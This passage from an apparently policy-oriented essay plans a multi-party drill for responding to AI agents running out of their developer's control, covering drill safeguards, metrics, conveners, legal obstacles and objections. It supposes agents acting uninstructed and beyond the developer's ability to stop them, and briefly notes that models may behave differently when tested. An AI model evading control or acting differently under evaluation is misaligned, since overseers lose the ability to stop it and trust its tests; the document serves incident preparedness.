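This drill uses scripted agents instead of live ones, since controllers can write the agents' logs and messages beforehand. If organisers use a language model to draft replies, it should have no internet access, software tools or real passwords, and a controller should read each reply before sending it.

Players practice without locking real accounts or stopping real models. For example, the developer's engineer can go through the company's usual approvals and then stop a harmless program on a separate test computer, which reveals any missing permission without interrupting customers. Before play and after each break, technicians check that exercise computers cannot reach an outside address. The false alarm at NORAD shows why they should check even when everyone believes the systems are separate.

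A safety controller, who has no responsibility for finishing the scenario, stops the drill if:

- an exercise message reaches anyone outside it;
- data leave the exercise network without an explanation;
- a player is about to change a real system;
- a participating organisation has a real emergency.

Any player can also stop the drill by saying an agreed phrase. Play resumes only when the safety controller and the affected organisation both agree. The organisers should accept that several stops might ruin the timetable.

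### What to measure

| Measure | How evaluators record it |
|---|---|
| Time to decision | From the developer's alert to a recorded choice to pause or continue |
| Time to first victim notification | From the moment any party can identify a victim until a person there receives usable facts |
| Share with a correct picture | Parties with a correct picture, divided by eight, at the end of each hour of play |
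| False containment | Hours during which a party believes the activity has stopped when it has not |
| Evidence kept | How many of 20 planned records somebody can still produce at hour 72 |
| Cost of containment | Hours of service lost by organisations that were never at risk |

The list includes losses caused by containment because players could otherwise score well by switching everything off in the first ten minutes. If a victim discovers the break-in itself, that doesn't count as notification. Otherwise, a developer that told nobody could get credit when a hospital noticed the break-in on its own.

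To measure the share of parties with a correct picture, evaluators privately ask each party at the end of every hour of play which organisations it knows are affected, whether the activity is continuing, who can stop it, and what caused it. A party has a correct picture if all four answers are correct. Until the evidence arrives at hour 23, the correct answer about the cause is "not yet known", so a confident guess counts as an error even if it turns out to be right.

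Suppose only two of the eight parties have a correct picture at hour 3. Controllers then review the eight parties' combined evidence. If it is enough to answer every question, the parties failed to share what they had. If it isn't, more phone calls wouldn't have helped, and at least one party needs better monitoring. OpenAI and Hugging Face may have been in the first situation when they spoke on 17 July.

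### Who could convene it

CISA is the obvious candidate to lead the drill in the United States, and Egan and colleagues would choose it. It already runs the Cyber Storm exercises, but it has fewer staff than it used to, and because it focuses on cyberattacks, it could again leave an incident without an attacker out of the scenario. CAISI knows more about how AI models behave, but it would need help from people who have run large exercises.

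The Frontier Model Forum could bring developers together, though victims might not trust an industry body to judge its own members. A regulator could perhaps compel companies to attend, but they would have good reason to hide their mistakes from it, so it is better as a player than as the organizer. A research organisation such as RAND has experience with games and no power to punish anyone, but it also can't make a chief executive attend.

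CISA could reasonably issue the invitations, with a non-profit running the control cell and keeping the records, and CAISI staff who are not playing checking the technical evidence. Splitting the work this way would slow the planning, but CISA would not be assessing its own players.

In the first drill, the foreign government should be a close ally. Egan and colleagues also want American and Chinese officials, academics and companies to discuss how to respond to AI incidents. They point out that in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on assistance after nuclear accidents. A joint drill with China would be much harder than signing a convention, because each side would watch how the other responds. The two governments could start by testing whether a message sent at night reaches someone who can act on it.

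### Legal and commercial obstacles

A developer will not want a cloud provider, a regulator or a foreign government to learn exactly how it monitors its agents. The organisers can protect these trade secrets by having the developer's staff play an invented company with similar procedures but a different technical system. The drill then no longer tests the developer's real controls, so the developer would have to test them privately, perhaps with one outside observer under a confidentiality agreement.

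Competition law is a smaller problem with only one developer, but in the poisoned manual scenario that developer has to warn its rivals. Rivals who discuss when to withdraw their products may look as if they are coordinating for commercial reasons. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise such concerns, though their statement may apply less clearly to information about an agent's uninstructed behaviour. A written agenda, a competition lawyer in the room and a ban on discussing prices, customers or launch dates would probably be enough. These precautions would make some conversation stilted and, more seriously, players may feel unable to discuss a joint pause, which could be the most useful response.

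Although the break-in in a drill is fictional, the after-action report might show that a company knew its staff could not stop a run, and a later victim's lawyers could use that as evidence. Egan and colleagues explain that existing laws protect proprietary information shared with the Department of Homeland Security from public disclosure and use in civil cases. One of those laws is the information-sharing act that Congress let lapse in 2025, and it may not cover drill findings anyway. Egan and colleagues would also give companies liability protection for cooperating with a proposed review board on AI incidents, which could compel disclosure.

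Participants in a drill could agree by contract not to use each other's findings in court, but the contract would not bind outsiders. Only legislation could do that, and it might deprive a victim of evidence of negligence. Any protection should therefore cover what people did in the drill, but not a company's later failure to fix the problems the drill revealed. For example, a developer that discovers in March that nobody can stop a run, and has done nothing about it by November, should get little protection.

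Classified information also makes a joint drill difficult, because the cyber agency may know from intelligence sources who is behind an attack, while the hospital's staff have no security clearance. Organisers can use invented, unclassified intelligence and ask the agency to prepare a short version it could release. Every party can then take part, but the drill won't show how long officials would need to approve the release of genuine intelligence. The government would have to rehearse that approval process separately.

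Publicity may deter developers from taking part more than any law. Few chief executives would risk the headline "AI company fails to stop its own agents", even over a simulated incident. But if the results stayed completely secret, every participant could claim success. Organisers could announce the participants and objectives beforehand, keep reporters out of the drill itself, and publish the measurements and the number of completed corrections after 90 days, without names. If only one participant is a developer, however, readers could easily tell which results are its own. Publishing the results of three drills together, each with a different developer, would hide individual companies better but take longer.

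### Objections to rehearsing the unprecedented

The most serious objection is that rehearsing the wrong scenario builds false confidence, as Britain's preparations for influenza arguably did before COVID-19. People who have spent a day chasing 400 simulated agents may feel prepared for incidents unlike the one they rehearsed.

Hidden causes reduce this danger by showing players that their first explanation can be wrong, and measurements give them something better to go on than how they feel. But some of the danger remains, because all three causes come from the same planners and share assumptions, above all that a developer can stop the agents. If the agents run on an open-weight model, nobody may be able to stop them. In the European exercises, according to RAND, the spread of a highly capable open-weight model created new problems because such models are harder to monitor and safeguard.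 A later edition of the drill should remove the developer and see what the other seven parties do.

Some details in a published scenario would help attackers, such as the name of the only engineer who can stop a run, or the hours when nobody is watching. The objectives, roles and general story are much less sensitive, since attackers can already read a detailed account of the Hugging Face breach. Organisers can publish these and keep the cause-specific evidence private until they no longer plan to reuse it. If they kept the whole drill secret, small organisations that could never design one themselves would be unable to borrow it.

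AI developers also train their models on public text, which could come to include the scenario. This hardly matters while the agents are scripted, but it might if organisers later used live models in a closed environment. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently when tested, so a model that recognised the scenario would be a poor stand-in for one that did not.

Drills can also become a substitute for prevention. A company might hold an impressive exercise because it is quicker than fixing its network, then cite the exercise as a reason to run riskier tests. Lee Clarke's work on plans that mainly reassure gives good reason to worry about this. Even an honest drill takes time away from prevention, because the engineers who take part are often the same people who would otherwise be improving the safeguards.

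Gruetzemacher observes that AI safety research has concentrated almost entirely on prevention, with very little on what to do once control has failed. A drill held one day a year is unlikely to draw much effort away from prevention. Regulators should still refuse to accept a drill as evidence that a model is safe, and developers should let the results limit what they do. If a developer's weekend staff cannot stop a run within 30 minutes, the company should not leave powerful agents running at weekends until they can.
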